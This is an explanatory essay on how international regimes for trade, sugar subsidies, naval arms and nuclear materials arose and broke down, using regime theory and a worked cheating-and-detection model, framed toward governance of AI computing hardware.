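# How oil, arms and trade came under international regimes, and what that history implies for computing hardware

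## What an international regime is and what problem it solves

An international regime is a set of principles, norms, rules and decision procedures that governments expect one another to follow on one subject, such as tariffs, exchange rates or nuclear material. Many regimes concern a resource with several holders, meaning states or firms that each own, produce or control a share of it. Since the nineteenth century, governments and companies have built regimes for market access, warships, uranium, oil, tin and advanced technology. Computing hardware, meaning the specialised chips that train and run AI models and the data centres built from them, is a newer resource that states compete over.

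### Krasner's definition

*Structural Causes and Regime Consequences* (Krasner, 1982) defines an international regime as having four parts. Principles are beliefs about facts, causes and what is right. Norms are standards of behaviour, expressed as rights and obligations. Rules are specific commands and prohibitions. Decision-making procedures are the prevailing practices for making and carrying out collective choices.

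*After Hegemony* (Keohane, 1984) explains that the monetary arrangements after the Second World War contained all four elements. The principle was to liberalise trade and payments. The norm was that no government should manipulate its exchange rate for national advantage. Between 1958 and 1971, the rules consisted of pegged exchange rates, and the procedures provided for consultation when a government wanted to change its peg. After 1973 currencies floated, so the old rules no longer applied, but governments still subscribed to the norm.

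Krasner treats new rules or procedures as changes within a regime. A regime ends or is replaced only when governments abandon its principles and norms. It can also weaken while formally intact, as practice drifts away from the rules. For example, spies who use diplomatic cover weaken the regime that protects diplomats, but they do it secretly and don't challenge its norms. The seizure of American diplomats in Iran, with the government's approval, openly challenged the regime itself.

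Keohane doubted that anyone could cleanly separate norms from rules, because they merge at the margin. He looked instead for injunctions specific enough for an observer to identify a breach and important enough for the breach to matter. This test is easier to use on historical cases, because a tonnage limit or an export quota leaves evidence that a belief about what is right often doesn't.

### Treaties, organisations and cartels

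A treaty is a written agreement between states, and it may be a single transaction. Krasner, following Keohane, distinguishes one-off agreements from regimes, which are meant to make further agreements easier to reach. Most regimes include treaties. According to the survey by Levy, Young and Zürn, nearly all environmental regimes include at least one formal agreement among states. But a regime can exist with few written rules. Keohane counts the understandings among the large oil companies after 1945 as a weak regime, although the ban on price-cutting rested more on the companies' practices than on formal rules.

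Restraint alone does not make a regime either. Krasner cites another political scientist, Robert Jervis, who argued that the limits the combatants observed in the Korean War were not a regime. They avoided bombing each other's sanctuaries out of short-term calculation, and their behaviour changed when their interests and power did. The economist Susan Strange went further, arguing that shifts in bargaining power easily upset most so-called regimes too.

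Stein (1982) argued in *Coordination and collaboration* that regimes are worth studying only if they are more than organisations and less than the whole of international relations. An organisation has staff, a budget and an address, but a regime can exist without them. For example, the common rules of the International Telegraph Union of 1865 were in force for two years before its members set up a permanent office.

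A cartel is an agreement among sellers to limit output or divide markets so as to raise or steady the price. It is defined by its aim, so it is also a regime if its rules outlast a single bargain. Calling an arrangement a regime does not imply approval. Stein gave OPEC, the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries, as an example of an "unprincipled" regime, and pointed out that sellers prefer collusion while the rest of society prefers competition.

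### What regimes are for

Regimes differ in what their members want from them.

| Aim | What members agree to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Opening access | Lower barriers to one another's goods | General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), 1947 |
| Capping one's own holdings | Stop at a fixed number of weapons | Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union, first agreements 1972 |
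| Denying others | Refuse certain sales to certain buyers | CoCom, the Western committee that restricted exports to the Soviet bloc from 1949 |
| Restricting sales to raise prices | Keep each seller to a quota, the amount it may produce or export | OPEC's output rules |
| Pooling against shortage | Share supplies in an emergency | The oil-sharing system of the International Energy Agency, 1974 |
| Setting a shared standard | Use the same codes, equipment and charges | International Telegraph Union, 1865 |

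These aims can conflict. Oil consumers set up their sharing system, Keohane writes, to counteract the threat of selective embargoes, so one group of states pooled oil because another group might withhold it. Regimes also differ in who bears the burden. Under a cap on weapons, members give up weapons they could otherwise have had. A supplier club, a group of exporters that agree on what they will not sell and to whom, puts much of the burden on buyers outside it, who then have good reason to find another supplier or make the goods themselves.

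### Coordination: the telegraph union of 1865

In 1852, a telegram from Paris to the Grand Duchy of Baden stopped at Strasbourg, where France and Baden ran a joint station. The French clerk wrote the text on a form and handed it to his colleague from Baden, who translated it into German and sent it on. This account comes from *Pre-1865 International Telegraph Agreements*, a history by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that grew out of the telegraph union.

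Governments first tried to remove such barriers through bilateral treaties. Prussia had signed fifteen telegraph treaties with other German states by the end of the 1840s. Its 1849 treaty with Austria gave Austrian telegrams priority on even dates and Prussian ones priority on odd dates. Regional unions followed, and by the end of 1858 three conventions overlapped. Depending on its route, a telegram might fall under the Stuttgart, Brussels and Berne conventions in turn, and their provisions differed slightly.

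France then invited the European states to Paris. Twenty took part, according to ITU's *The 1865 International Telegraph Conference*, and a committee made up mostly of the directors of national networks met sixteen times to work out the text. The governments signed it on 17 May 1865. They adopted Morse code and its instruments, and a table of charges in a single currency, the French franc. According to ITU, they put basic principles in a Convention and administrative details in separate Regulations, and agreed to revise the Convention at periodic conferences. Each state kept the right to stop messages it considered dangerous to its security. Denmark signed alongside Prussia and Austria, which it had fought the year before.

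Britain stayed away because private companies owned its networks. The participants reasonably expected the British to follow the terms anyway. A company that used a different code would have gained nothing, because the office across the Channel could not have read its signals. Stein calls this a coordination problem. The parties share an interest in avoiding one bad outcome and may disagree about which rule to adopt, but once the rule is in place, nobody gains by breaking it. Such a rule is self-enforcing in the strict sense that a breach itself immediately harms whoever commits it, without any need for the others to retaliate.

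The charges were probably a less pure case than the code, because a state on a busy route could have earned more by overcharging for transit, and a shared code would not have removed that incentive. The published table of charges would at least have made an overcharge easy to spot.

The union's successor, the ITU, still sets standards, now including standards for AI. At its conference in Doha in November 2026, 179 of its 194 member states attended and 158 signed the Final Acts, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*. Members brought conflicting proposals about the ITU's role in governing the internet. Even when standards are self-enforcing, governments still argue over which standards to have and who should write them.

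### Collaboration: a worked example

Limits on weapons or on coffee exports pose a different problem. Every party does better when all keep the limit than when none does, but each does better still by exceeding it while the others comply. Stein calls this a collaboration problem and argues that it requires formal mechanisms to watch for cheating and secure compliance. Fearon (1998) reports in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that Stein's examples include the SALT agreements and the International Coffee Agreement. The prisoners' dilemma is the usual model and fits this problem. In that game, two players who each follow their own interest end up worse off than if both had cooperated. Duncan Snidal (1985) warned in *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma* against using it to model every cooperation problem.

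Suppose two oil exporters agree to hold back output. In each round, say a quarter of a year, they receive the following payoffs, with exporter A's listed first.

| | B keeps the deal | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the deal** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A cheats** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round, each side does better by cheating, whatever the other side does. If B keeps the deal, A gets 5 by cheating and 3 by keeping it. If B cheats, A gets 1 by cheating and 0 by keeping the deal. The same is true for B, so both cheat and get 1 each, although they would have gotten 3 each if both had kept the deal.

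Repetition changes the sums. Let d be the weight that each side gives to the next round, so that at d = 0.8 a payoff of 1 next round is worth 0.8 now. Suppose that the victim discovers cheating after k rounds, and that the deal then ends for good and leaves both sides with 1 per round. Keeping the deal for ever is worth

3 + 3d + 3d² + … = 3 / (1 − d).

Cheating brings 5 in each of the k undetected rounds and 1 in every round afterwards, which is worth

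[5(1 − d^k) + d^k] / (1 − d).

The deal holds when keeping it is worth at least as much as cheating. That requires 3 ≥ 5 − 4d^k, or

d^k ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5.

The numerator is the extra gain from a round of successful cheating, and the denominator is what the cheat loses per round once the deal collapses.

| Rounds before discovery (k) | Lowest d at which the deal holds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
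| 2 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.84 |
| 12 | 0.94 |

If exporters have d = 0.8, keeping the deal is worth 15 to each of them. Cheating is worth 9 if the other side finds out after one round, and 16.8 if it takes four. The exporters are equally greedy and patient in both cases, so learning about each other's output more slowly is enough to break the agreement.

Slow detection makes cheating more attractive in two ways. The cheat collects the high payoff in every round before discovery, and until then the honest side gets nothing. The punishment also comes later, so it weighs less in the decision to cheat. A government that expects to learn of cheating a year late therefore has a good reason not to sign.

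Fearon published a general version in which time runs continuously. A lone cheat gains a per unit of time, a state gets z when both honour the deal, and mutual cheating costs it c. States discount the future at rate r, and Δ is the "detection lag", the time that passes before the other side can detect or respond to cheating. Rearranged, his condition for a state to keep the deal is

e^(−rΔ) ≥ (a − z) / (a + c).

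The left side corresponds to d^k. With a = 5, z = 3 and c = −1 (mutual cheating yields 1 in the example, so its cost is negative), the right side is again 0.5. Fearon notes that if states could detect and respond to a breach instantly, cheating would bring no short-term gain and there would be no enforcement problem.

Fearon's model also implies that states have no incentive to negotiate seriously when they expect monitoring and enforcement to fail. Serious negotiations, and therefore the agreements on record, should come mostly from fields where the parties thought they could catch cheats, so the history of regimes is likely to make agreement in other fields look more achievable than it is. Technology can change where cheating is detectable. In Fearon's example, satellites made it possible to monitor arms, which made new treaties feasible.

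### What the example leaves out

The example of the two exporters assumes they have already settled the terms of their deal. Fearon's main objection to sorting problems into coordination or collaboration is that most real ones involve both. States first bargain over which of several possible deals to adopt, and then have to enforce it. The terms affect how easy the deal is to enforce. If the exporters divide the same total as 4 and 2, the side with 2 keeps the deal only when d^k is at least (5 − 2)/(5 − 1) = 0.75, which requires a d of about 0.93 if discovery takes four rounds. Patience makes a deal easier to keep, but it also raises the value of getting better terms, so patient states may hold out longer before they agree.

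Stein thought that repetition alone would rarely produce cooperation in international politics, because states can disappear and the stakes are often too high to risk being cheated even once. Some states may also care less about their own payoff than about their lead over a rival. In the example, neither state leads when both keep the deal or both cheat, but a lone cheat leads by 5, so no value of d could sustain an agreement between such states. Krasner accordingly holds that regimes cannot matter where states seek only to maximise their lead over others, and he cites Jervis on how few regimes exist in security compared with economics.

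Ending the deal for good also punishes the honest side, whose payoff falls from 3 to 1. Fearon assumes this punishment for convenience and says that no substantive result depends on it. In *Implications for climate-change policy of research on cooperation in social dilemmas*, a 2008 World Bank background paper, Timothy Irwin concluded that cooperation does better when cooperators can punish a defector without withdrawing their own cooperation. He also recommended more, and more timely, public information about who is defecting, which would in effect make k smaller.

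### Six questions for any regime

The theory suggests what to ask of an actual agreement, whether it concerned battleships or tin.

1. **How many holders were there?** If there are two exporters, each knows whose extra barrels are on the market. Twenty may see the price fall and not know whom to blame.
2. **What event preceded the deal?** A war, a glut or an embargo can change what governments think it costs them to go without an agreement. New technology or a change of government can do the same.
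3. **What could the parties count?** Verification, the means by which one party finds out whether another keeps an agreement, needs something to measure. A warship in harbour is easier to count than a stockpile underground, and the difference goes straight into k.
4. **Who paid?** Somebody has to bear the cost of inspectors, unsold output or scrapped ships. A hegemon, a state so much stronger than the others that it can pay for or impose common rules, may carry most of it, though scholars disagree about whether regimes need one.
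5. **What happened to cheats?** The others may retaliate in kind, expel the cheat, abandon the agreement or look away.
6. **How long did it last?** The date on which a treaty lapsed is only a first answer. A text can stay in force long after governments have stopped expecting one another to follow it, and some norms outlive the rules that first expressed them.

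## Tariff treaties and naval limits, 1860 to 1939

### The Anglo-French treaty of 1860

On 23 January 1860 Britain and France signed the Cobden-Chevalier treaty, a commercial agreement that much of Europe soon imitated. It is named after Richard Cobden, the British free-trade campaigner who negotiated it, and Michel Chevalier, the French economist who helped prepare it. Both governments wanted it partly to improve relations, which French support for Italian unification had strained. French manufacturers objected, but Emperor Napoleon III had constitutional authority over trade policy and could overrule them.

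Britain cut its duties on lighter wines by about 80 percent and dropped its remaining duties on silk goods. France replaced its bans on British manufactures with duties of about 15 percent, or about 10 percent on semi-finished goods. *Effects of Bilateralism and the MFN Clause on International Trade* (Lampe, 2009) describes the result as closer to moderate protection than to free trade. Each government obtained the cuts its exporters wanted.

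The treaty also promised most-favoured-nation treatment, which obliged each country to give the other the best terms it gave anyone else. In an example with invented rates, France charges a 30 percent duty on all foreign cloth and cuts it to 15 percent for Britain. Belgian weavers still face the 30 percent duty, so they press their government for a treaty of their own. Belgium offers France lower duties on silk, and in return France cuts its duty on Belgian cloth to 10 percent. France must then cut its duty on British cloth to 10 percent too, although Britain has offered nothing new.

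| French duty on cloth | From Britain | From Belgium |
|---|---|---|
| Before the treaties | 30% | 30% |
| After the treaty with Britain | 15% | 30% |
| After the treaty with Belgium | 10% | 10% |

France made further cuts in its treaties with Belgium and Prussia. It kept its lower rates for countries that signed, so each new treaty left the remaining outsiders at a greater disadvantage. Britain could not have started such a chain of treaties because, on principle, it gave its reductions to every country at once and had little left to offer in later talks. By 1875 European governments had ratified 55 treaties with most-favoured-nation clauses. Lampe counts 22 with new tariff cuts and 33 that only granted equal treatment.

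The clause has a drawback. In this example, Britain got the 10 percent rate without making a concession of its own, and Belgium's advantage over other suppliers would last only until France signed its next treaty. A conditional version, sometimes called the American clause, avoided this by extending a new concession only to partners that gave something in return. The United States bargained on that basis from the late 1880s, according to American Foreign Relations' *Most-Favored-Nation Principle*, having earlier refused to negotiate over its high tariffs.

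Economists disagree about how much the European treaties achieved. In *Does Bilateralism Promote Trade?*, Accominotti and Flandreau (2006) measured customs revenue as a share of imports, and imports as a share of national income, across ten countries. They found that protection had been falling well before 1860 and fell more slowly afterwards, and concluded that the treaties did nothing to expand trade. Lampe replied that total trade is the wrong measure because the negotiations hardly covered grain and raw materials. Lampe studied 21 groups of goods traded among seven countries between 1857 and 1875 and found that exports grew in many of the groups where governments had cut duties, especially manufactures and luxuries, but not by enough to show up in total trade. The two findings are compatible, and together they suggest that the treaties helped particular exporters without changing the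 overall course of trade.

### A network with no centre

*Coping with Shocks and Shifts* (Irwin and O'Rourke, 2013) emphasises that no multilateral structure stood behind these agreements. The network had no secretariat to collect complaints and no court to rule on a breach. A government that felt wronged could protest, raise its own duties or let its treaty expire.

Cheating was easy to detect because governments publish their tariffs and exporters notice at once when they have to pay more. But the treaties ran for limited terms, so a government that wanted higher duties could wait for a treaty to lapse and then raise them without cheating.

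Many European governments moved away from low tariffs after the Franco-Prussian War and the financial crisis of 1873. Growth slowed, and cheap grain from overseas cut the rents of European landowners. Governments depended on customs duties for revenue and had few subsidies or insurance schemes to help people who lost out. Germany raised its duties on iron and rye in 1879, and by 1882 all the French concessions had gone. In 1875 some officials in the British Foreign Office conceived of a European tariff union, but the government never pursued it.

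The most-favoured-nation clause largely survived, so governments that raised their duties generally went on treating their treaty partners alike. Trade kept growing until 1914 because railways and steamships cut transport costs by more than tariffs rose.

### The sugar convention of 1902

In the late nineteenth century, governments in continental Europe paid subsidies, known as bounties, to their beet sugar producers. The bounties were expensive, but a government that ended them on its own would have lost its export markets to the others. Sugar prices fell so low that cane growers in the British West Indies faced ruin. Fakhri (2014), in *The institutionalisation of free trade and empire*, argues that concern for the stability of these colonies shaped the agreement that followed.

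Britain, Germany, France, Austria-Hungary and five other states signed the *International Convention Relative to Bounties on Sugar* (1903) in Brussels on 5 March 1902. It obliged members to abolish their bounties and to have revenue officers watch sugar factories day and night. The officers could enter every part of a factory, but they worked for their own governments, so no member had foreign inspectors on its soil.

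The penalty was a special import duty at least as large as the bounty. If a government paid its exporters 5 francs per 100 kilograms, members had to charge at least that much extra on the sugar or ban it. The exporter then gained nothing, and the subsidy went to the importing country's treasury. Members could punish a subsidy without ending the agreement, whereas the two oil exporters in the earlier example could punish cheating only by ending their deal.

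The convention also dealt with hidden subsidies. A producer behind a high tariff could overcharge buyers at home and use the profit to sell cheaply abroad. The convention therefore limited the surtax, the gap between the tax on foreign sugar and the tax on domestic sugar, to 6 francs per 100 kilograms of refined sugar. It counted half of any excess as a bounty. A country with a surtax of 10 francs exceeded the limit by 4 francs, so the convention treated it as paying a bounty of 2 francs.

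A Permanent Commission in Brussels decided which countries paid bounties and estimated the amount for countries outside the convention. Each member had one vote, a majority was enough, and the finding took effect within two months. A state that disagreed had eight days to appeal, and the commission then had a month to give its final decision. Fakhri calls the result arguably the first modern multilateral trade institution. Some British members of parliament thought it infringed national sovereignty, and Russia at first stayed out because the commission could decide whether a bounty existed.

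The commission did use its powers, and a question in Hansard (1904), the record of British parliamentary debates, lists several of its decisions. It had outvoted Britain by eight to one over surtaxes on sugared products, found bounties in Canada, Australia and the South African Customs Union, and fixed a penal duty of 3.63 francs per 100 kilograms on Canadian refined sugar. But Britain had declared when it ratified the convention that it would never penalise sugar from its self-governing colonies or let the commission consider the matter.

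Britain was the world's largest sugar market, so a threat to shut out subsidised sugar meant little without British participation. But British buyers had benefited from the subsidies. The press telegram *Sugar. The Brussels Convention* reported in July 1907 that the other members were looking for a way to keep Britain in as the first five-year term ran out. An additional act that August released Britain from the duty to penalise subsidised sugar. Britain left altogether on 1 September 1913, which in Fakhri's account effectively ended the regime.

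### The tariff of 1930 and the act of 1934

The First World War left import quotas, exchange controls and new industries that depended on protection. Britain could no longer anchor an open trading system, and the United States, now the dominant economy, raised its tariff in 1922. The later theory of hegemonic stability, which holds that an open world economy needs a dominant power, draws heavily on this period. A World Economic Conference in 1927 tried to restore the most-favoured-nation clause but had accomplished little when a recession began.

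American farmers had borrowed to expand during the First World War and then suffered a decade of low prices. Herbert Hoover promised them higher agricultural tariffs during his 1928 presidential campaign. Congress set each rate itself, and in the final stage senators traded votes on individual goods, so a bill meant to help farmers came to protect manufacturers too. Hoover signed the Smoot-Hawley tariff on 17 June 1930. It raised the average duty on taxable imports by about six percentage points.

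Thirty-five countries and colonies had protested against the Smoot-Hawley tariff bill by the autumn of 1929, according to *The Smoot-Hawley Trade War* (Mitchener, Wandschneider and O'Rourke, 2021). Canada imposed extra duties on 16 products that made up nearly a third of its imports from the United States. Italy at least doubled its duties on cars, and Spain singled out cars, tyres and sewing machines. Many of these countries had to give the United States most-favoured-nation treatment. They could technically comply by charging the same duty on all foreign cars, knowing that most were American.

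American exports to the retaliating countries fell by 28 to 32 percent as a result, according to the final version of the study by Mitchener, Wandschneider and O'Rourke (2022). In the earlier version, exports to countries that had protested without openly retaliating also fell, by 15 to 22 percent. The effect on total world trade was probably much smaller, because the Depression had already destroyed so much demand. American imports fell by 41 percent between mid-1930 and late 1932, and Mitchener and colleagues cite an estimate by the economic historian Douglas Irwin that they would have fallen by 32 percent even if tariff rates had not changed.

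Trade then shifted into blocs. Britain and its dominions agreed at Ottawa in 1932 to give one another trade preferences, and the empire's share of British imports rose from 30 percent in 1929 to 42 percent in 1938. The share of Japan's imports from its own sphere of influence rose from 26 to 45 percent over the same years.

The Reciprocal Trade Agreements Act of 1934 authorised the president to cut American tariffs by up to half in exchange for foreign concessions, without a separate vote in Congress on each agreement. Previously, an industry that wanted protection could lobby for its own rate, and few members of Congress had a strong reason to refuse. The act gave exporters a reason to lobby for lower American duties, because each cut came with a cut in a foreign duty. The United States concluded nearly two dozen bilateral agreements. Irwin and O'Rourke judge that they did little for trade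 in the 1930s, but the Roosevelt administration later used the act in building the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade of 1947.

### The Washington naval treaty

The United States, Britain and Japan had fought on the same side in the First World War, but by 1921 they were competing to build warships. American plans would have produced a fleet of 50 modern battleships. Japan's parliament had approved a fleet of eight battleships and eight battlecruisers, and naval spending took up nearly a third of the national budget. Britain was planning eight very large ships during a recession. The US Congress had already resisted President Wilson's latest expansion plan.

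Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened a conference in Washington on 12 November 1921 by proposing that the powers stop building capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers, for ten years. The United States would give up 30 existing or planned ships, Britain 23 and Japan 17, about 1.9 million tons in all. The three fleets would then stand in a ratio of 5:5:3.

Japanese naval doctrine required a fleet 70 percent as large as the American one, but the ratio allowed 60. Katō Kanji, the delegation's chief naval aide, wanted to hold out for more because American industry could outbuild Japan in a war. Katō Tomosaburō, the head of the delegation, concluded from the same fact that Japan would lose an unrestricted race, and that even 60 percent was therefore better than no limit.

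American officials knew how far Japan would go because the Cipher Bureau, a secret codebreaking office under Herbert Yardley, was reading the cables between Tokyo and its delegates. In one cable in late November, Tokyo told the delegates to try for 65 percent and to accept 60 if necessary, provided that they got limits on fortifications in the Pacific. Hughes insisted on 60, and Japan accepted in December. Yardley revealed the codebreaking in a 1931 book, which gave Japanese opponents of the naval treaties another grievance.

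In return for Japan accepting the lower ratio, the United States, Britain and Japan agreed not to build new bases or fortifications across much of the Pacific, which left Japan the strongest power in the western Pacific. Japan also wanted to keep the *Mutsu*, a new battleship that schoolchildren had helped to pay for. According to the history site Naval Gazing (2018), Japan kept the ship and agreed to scrap more of its older ones, the United States finished two battleships that were over 90 percent complete, and Britain could build two new ones. Once the new British ships were ready, the *Treaty Between the Five Powers Concerning the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1922) required Britain to dispose of four named older battleships.

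The five powers signed on 6 February 1922. The limits for capital ships applied to each fleet once it had replaced its old ships.

| | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The treaty limited new capital ships to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns, and most carriers to 27,000 tons. It limited other warships to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but did not limit their number. It also kept navies from weighing their ships in whatever way suited them by defining "standard displacement" as the weight of a ship ready for sea, with crew, ammunition and stores but without fuel or reserve boiler water.

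### Counting ships without inspectors

The treaty did not provide for inspections. Governments had to tell one another when they laid down a replacement ship and what its displacement would be, but otherwise they relied on what anyone could see. A battleship took thousands of workers around three years to build, and only a small number of shipyards could build one. Parliaments voted the money in public, naval attachés tracked each fleet, and published yearbooks listed its ships.

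Slow construction also made cheating less attractive. In the model of the two oil exporters, the cheat profits in every round before discovery, but a navy that secretly began a battleship would gain nothing until the ship went to sea. A rival that noticed after a year would still have two years to start its own. For capital ships, the detection lag in Fearon's model was therefore close to zero.

The weight of ships was harder to check than their number. Italy built cruisers that exceeded the 10,000-ton limit, and the British found out about one of them, the *Gorizia*, when it docked at Gibraltar for repairs in 1936. Italy suffered no penalty. France openly exceeded its allowance for new battleships in 1935 and 1936. When Britain objected, the French replied that Britain had itself undermined the Treaty of Versailles by agreeing to German naval rearmament.

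### Cruisers, the London treaty and Japan's exit

No navy wanted to build smaller cruisers than its rivals could, so all five navies began building up to the treaty limit of 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns. Britain and the United States failed to agree on cruisers at Geneva in 1927 because Britain wanted many for its imperial trade routes and the United States wanted fewer, larger ones. France and Italy had declined to take part.

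The London treaty of 1930, formally the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, closed much of this gap for the United States, Britain and Japan. It allowed them 18, 15 and 12 heavy cruisers respectively and limited their tonnage in light cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Japan got equality with the United States in submarines and about 70 percent of the American tonnage in light cruisers and destroyers, but only 60 percent in heavy cruisers. France and Italy did not accept these limits. All five powers agreed to lay down no replacement capital ships from 1931 to 1936, except for tonnage that France and Italy had already been entitled to begin under the Washington treaty. An escape clause let a party exceed its limits if construction by a country not bound by them threatened its security.

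Japan's prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, accepted the London terms over the objections of the naval general staff. His opponents accused him of usurping the emperor's command of the armed forces. In November 1930 a nationalist shot Hamaguchi, who died the following year. Opponents of the treaties gained control of the navy and forced out many officers who had supported them.

American policy also made the ratio less acceptable to Japan. The United States had kept its fleet below the treaty limits, so Japan's real strength was above 60 percent of the American total. In 1934 Congress authorised building up to the limits, which would have removed that advantage. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the treaty, and demanded a common upper limit for the largest navies. The other powers refused, and the Japanese delegates walked out of a new conference in London in January 1936.

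The Washington limits expired at the end of 1936. Britain, the United States and France had signed a further treaty that limited battleship guns to 14 inches, or 16 inches if Japan or Italy stayed out. In 1937 Japan laid down the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons with 18-inch guns.

### The early arms-traffic conventions

Governments were less successful at limiting the sale of weapons. The Brussels Act of 1890, an agreement against the African slave trade, banned imports of modern rifles across most of the continent. The colonial powers also had an interest in keeping such rifles away from Africans who might resist their rule. The act came into force, but it relied on the customs officers of rival empires to enforce it, and rifles went on reaching Ethiopia through the French port of Djibouti.

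The arms convention signed at Saint-Germain in 1919 would have required licences for arms exports and banned most sales to countries that did not join. The United States refused to ratify it, partly so that it could sell to Latin American governments outside the convention. Other producers would not restrict their own firms while American firms could take the business.

A new convention at Geneva in 1925 dropped that ban and relied on licences and published statistics. Countries without arms industries complained that the figures would reveal everything they bought, while producers could arm themselves in private. The convention needed fourteen ratifications and never came into force. A protocol against the use of gas and bacteriological weapons, signed at the same conference, took effect in 1928 and remains in force.

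### The cases side by side

| | Tariff treaties from 1860 | Sugar convention, 1902 | Naval treaties, 1922 and 1930 | Arms-traffic conventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Holders** | Two at first, then most of Europe | Nine signatories and one dominant market | Five navies, three of them large | Many sellers and buyers |
| **Preceding event** | Anglo-French tension over Italy | Collapse of the sugar price | End of a war and a costly building race | Slave trade, then surplus weapons from the war |
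| **What they could count** | Published tariff rates | Factory output and tax laws | Ships, and less easily their weight | Licences and declared shipments |
| **Who paid** | Protected industries | Beet producers and sugar buyers | Shipyards and naval ambitions | Exporters, and buyers who lost secrecy |
| **What happened to cheats** | Protest or higher duties | A duty equal to the bounty | No set penalty | Little or nothing |
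| **How long it lasted** | Low tariffs to the late 1870s, equal treatment longer | 1903 to 1913 | 1923 to 1936 | 1890 act in force but leaky, later two largely ineffective |

The first three regimes broke down because members left or let their commitments expire, not because of hidden cheating, since governments could see what the others were doing. Verification protects a government from surprises but does not give its partners a reason to stay. The sugar convention had the strongest penalties, but even these could not keep Britain in.

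### Did the naval treaties restrain anyone?

From the signing of the Washington treaty to the end of 1936, the United States, Britain and Japan together laid down only two battleships, both of which the treaty had allowed Britain. In 1924 the United States even sank the *Washington*, a battleship about three-quarters complete, as a target. Defenders of the treaties see this as more than a decade of restraint that freed money for other purposes and eased relations among three navies suspicious of one another.

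Sceptics answer that none of the three could have kept up the naval race. Congress was reluctant to pay, and Britain was cutting its budget. Japan entered the talks with about 55 percent of American capital ship strength and a much smaller economy, so the 60 percent ratio was hardly a sacrifice. On this view, the treaty recorded what the governments would have done anyway, and it failed as soon as one of them wanted to do something different.

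The same governments, with the same budgets, competed in building cruisers, whose numbers they had left unlimited. This suggests that thrift alone would not have stopped them from building battleships, though the comparison is imperfect because cruisers cost much less. Each government was willing to hold back if the others did, and the treaty gave it reason to expect that they would.

Japan's willingness to accept naval limits depended on who governed. Katō Tomosaburō preferred a limit to an arms race that Japan would lose, but the officers who controlled the navy in 1934 did not. The treaty could not change their minds, but it required two years' notice of withdrawal, and Britain and the United States used the time to design new battleships.

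## Nuclear materials and weapons, 1946 to 2026

Nuclear weapons are harder to count than battleships, which rival navies could see from the shore. A weapon needs only a few kilograms of metal, and the plants that produce the metal can also produce fuel for power stations. Governments that wanted to control nuclear weapons after 1945 therefore had to decide what to count and who could be trusted to count it.

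The explosive metal in a nuclear weapon is either uranium or plutonium. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain an explosion. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 percent and weapons use about 90 percent, but the same machines can enrich uranium to either level. Plutonium forms in uranium fuel inside a reactor, and a chemical process called reprocessing separates it from the spent fuel.

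### The Acheson-Lilienthal report

In January 1946 the American secretary of state, James Byrnes, asked a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal to study how the world might control atomic energy. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer led the consultants who wrote most of its report. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), the consultants assumed from the start that inspections would not be enough. They proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations that would own all uranium mines and run every plant capable of making bomb material. Countries could still run their own power stations and laboratories, using fuel and licences from the authority.

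International ownership would have made cheating easy to recognise, because only an international authority could have enriched uranium and any national enrichment plant would have been a breach. When countries may enrich uranium for their own reactors, inspectors have to work out what each plant is for.

The consultants also planned for the scheme's collapse. They wanted to spread the authority's plants among countries in a "strategic balance", so that no country would be far ahead if governments seized the plants on their soil. One weakness of the report was its reliance on "denaturing", mixing reactor fuel with another isotope to make it useless for bombs. Other scientists soon objected that this was impractical, and it never worked as hoped. The report left open what would happen to existing American bombs. It also did not cover enforcement, because the consultants did not want to suggest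 mistrust of the Soviet Union, according to an official American history published by OSTI, the Energy Department's information office.

### The Baruch Plan and the order of steps

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch kept the international authority but gave private industry a larger role in mining and refining. He also added penalties. In his speech of 14 June 1946, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he called for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" that no country could veto. He estimated that a government that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

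Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered five days later with a plan to ban the bomb outright.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mines and refining** | International ownership | International oversight, private firms allowed | National |
| **Dangerous plants** | Owned and run by the authority | Owned or managed by the authority | National |
| **Penalties** | None specified | Swift, with no veto | Set by each country's own laws, veto kept |
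| **American bombs** | Phased transfer, details left open | Disposal once controls work | Destruction within three months |

The two governments differed most sharply over the order of steps. Under Baruch's plan, the authority would first survey the world's uranium, including Soviet deposits, then take over the dangerous plants. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only when the whole system was working. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because Washington could have obtained the survey results and then withdrawn. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of its uranium and of its scientific progress, and that Baruch was asking it to give up both before the United States decided whether to continue.

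Gromyko's sequence shifted the risk to the United States, which would have had to destroy its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

The commission approved Baruch's proposals in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union blocked the proposals with its veto in the Security Council.

### Why the plan failed

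Some explanations blame the negotiators. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report, and he spent months on the veto. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought the veto hardly mattered, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war regardless of the voting rules. American officials were also badly informed. One war plan from January 1946 was based on having 196 atomic bombs, when the country had about seven.

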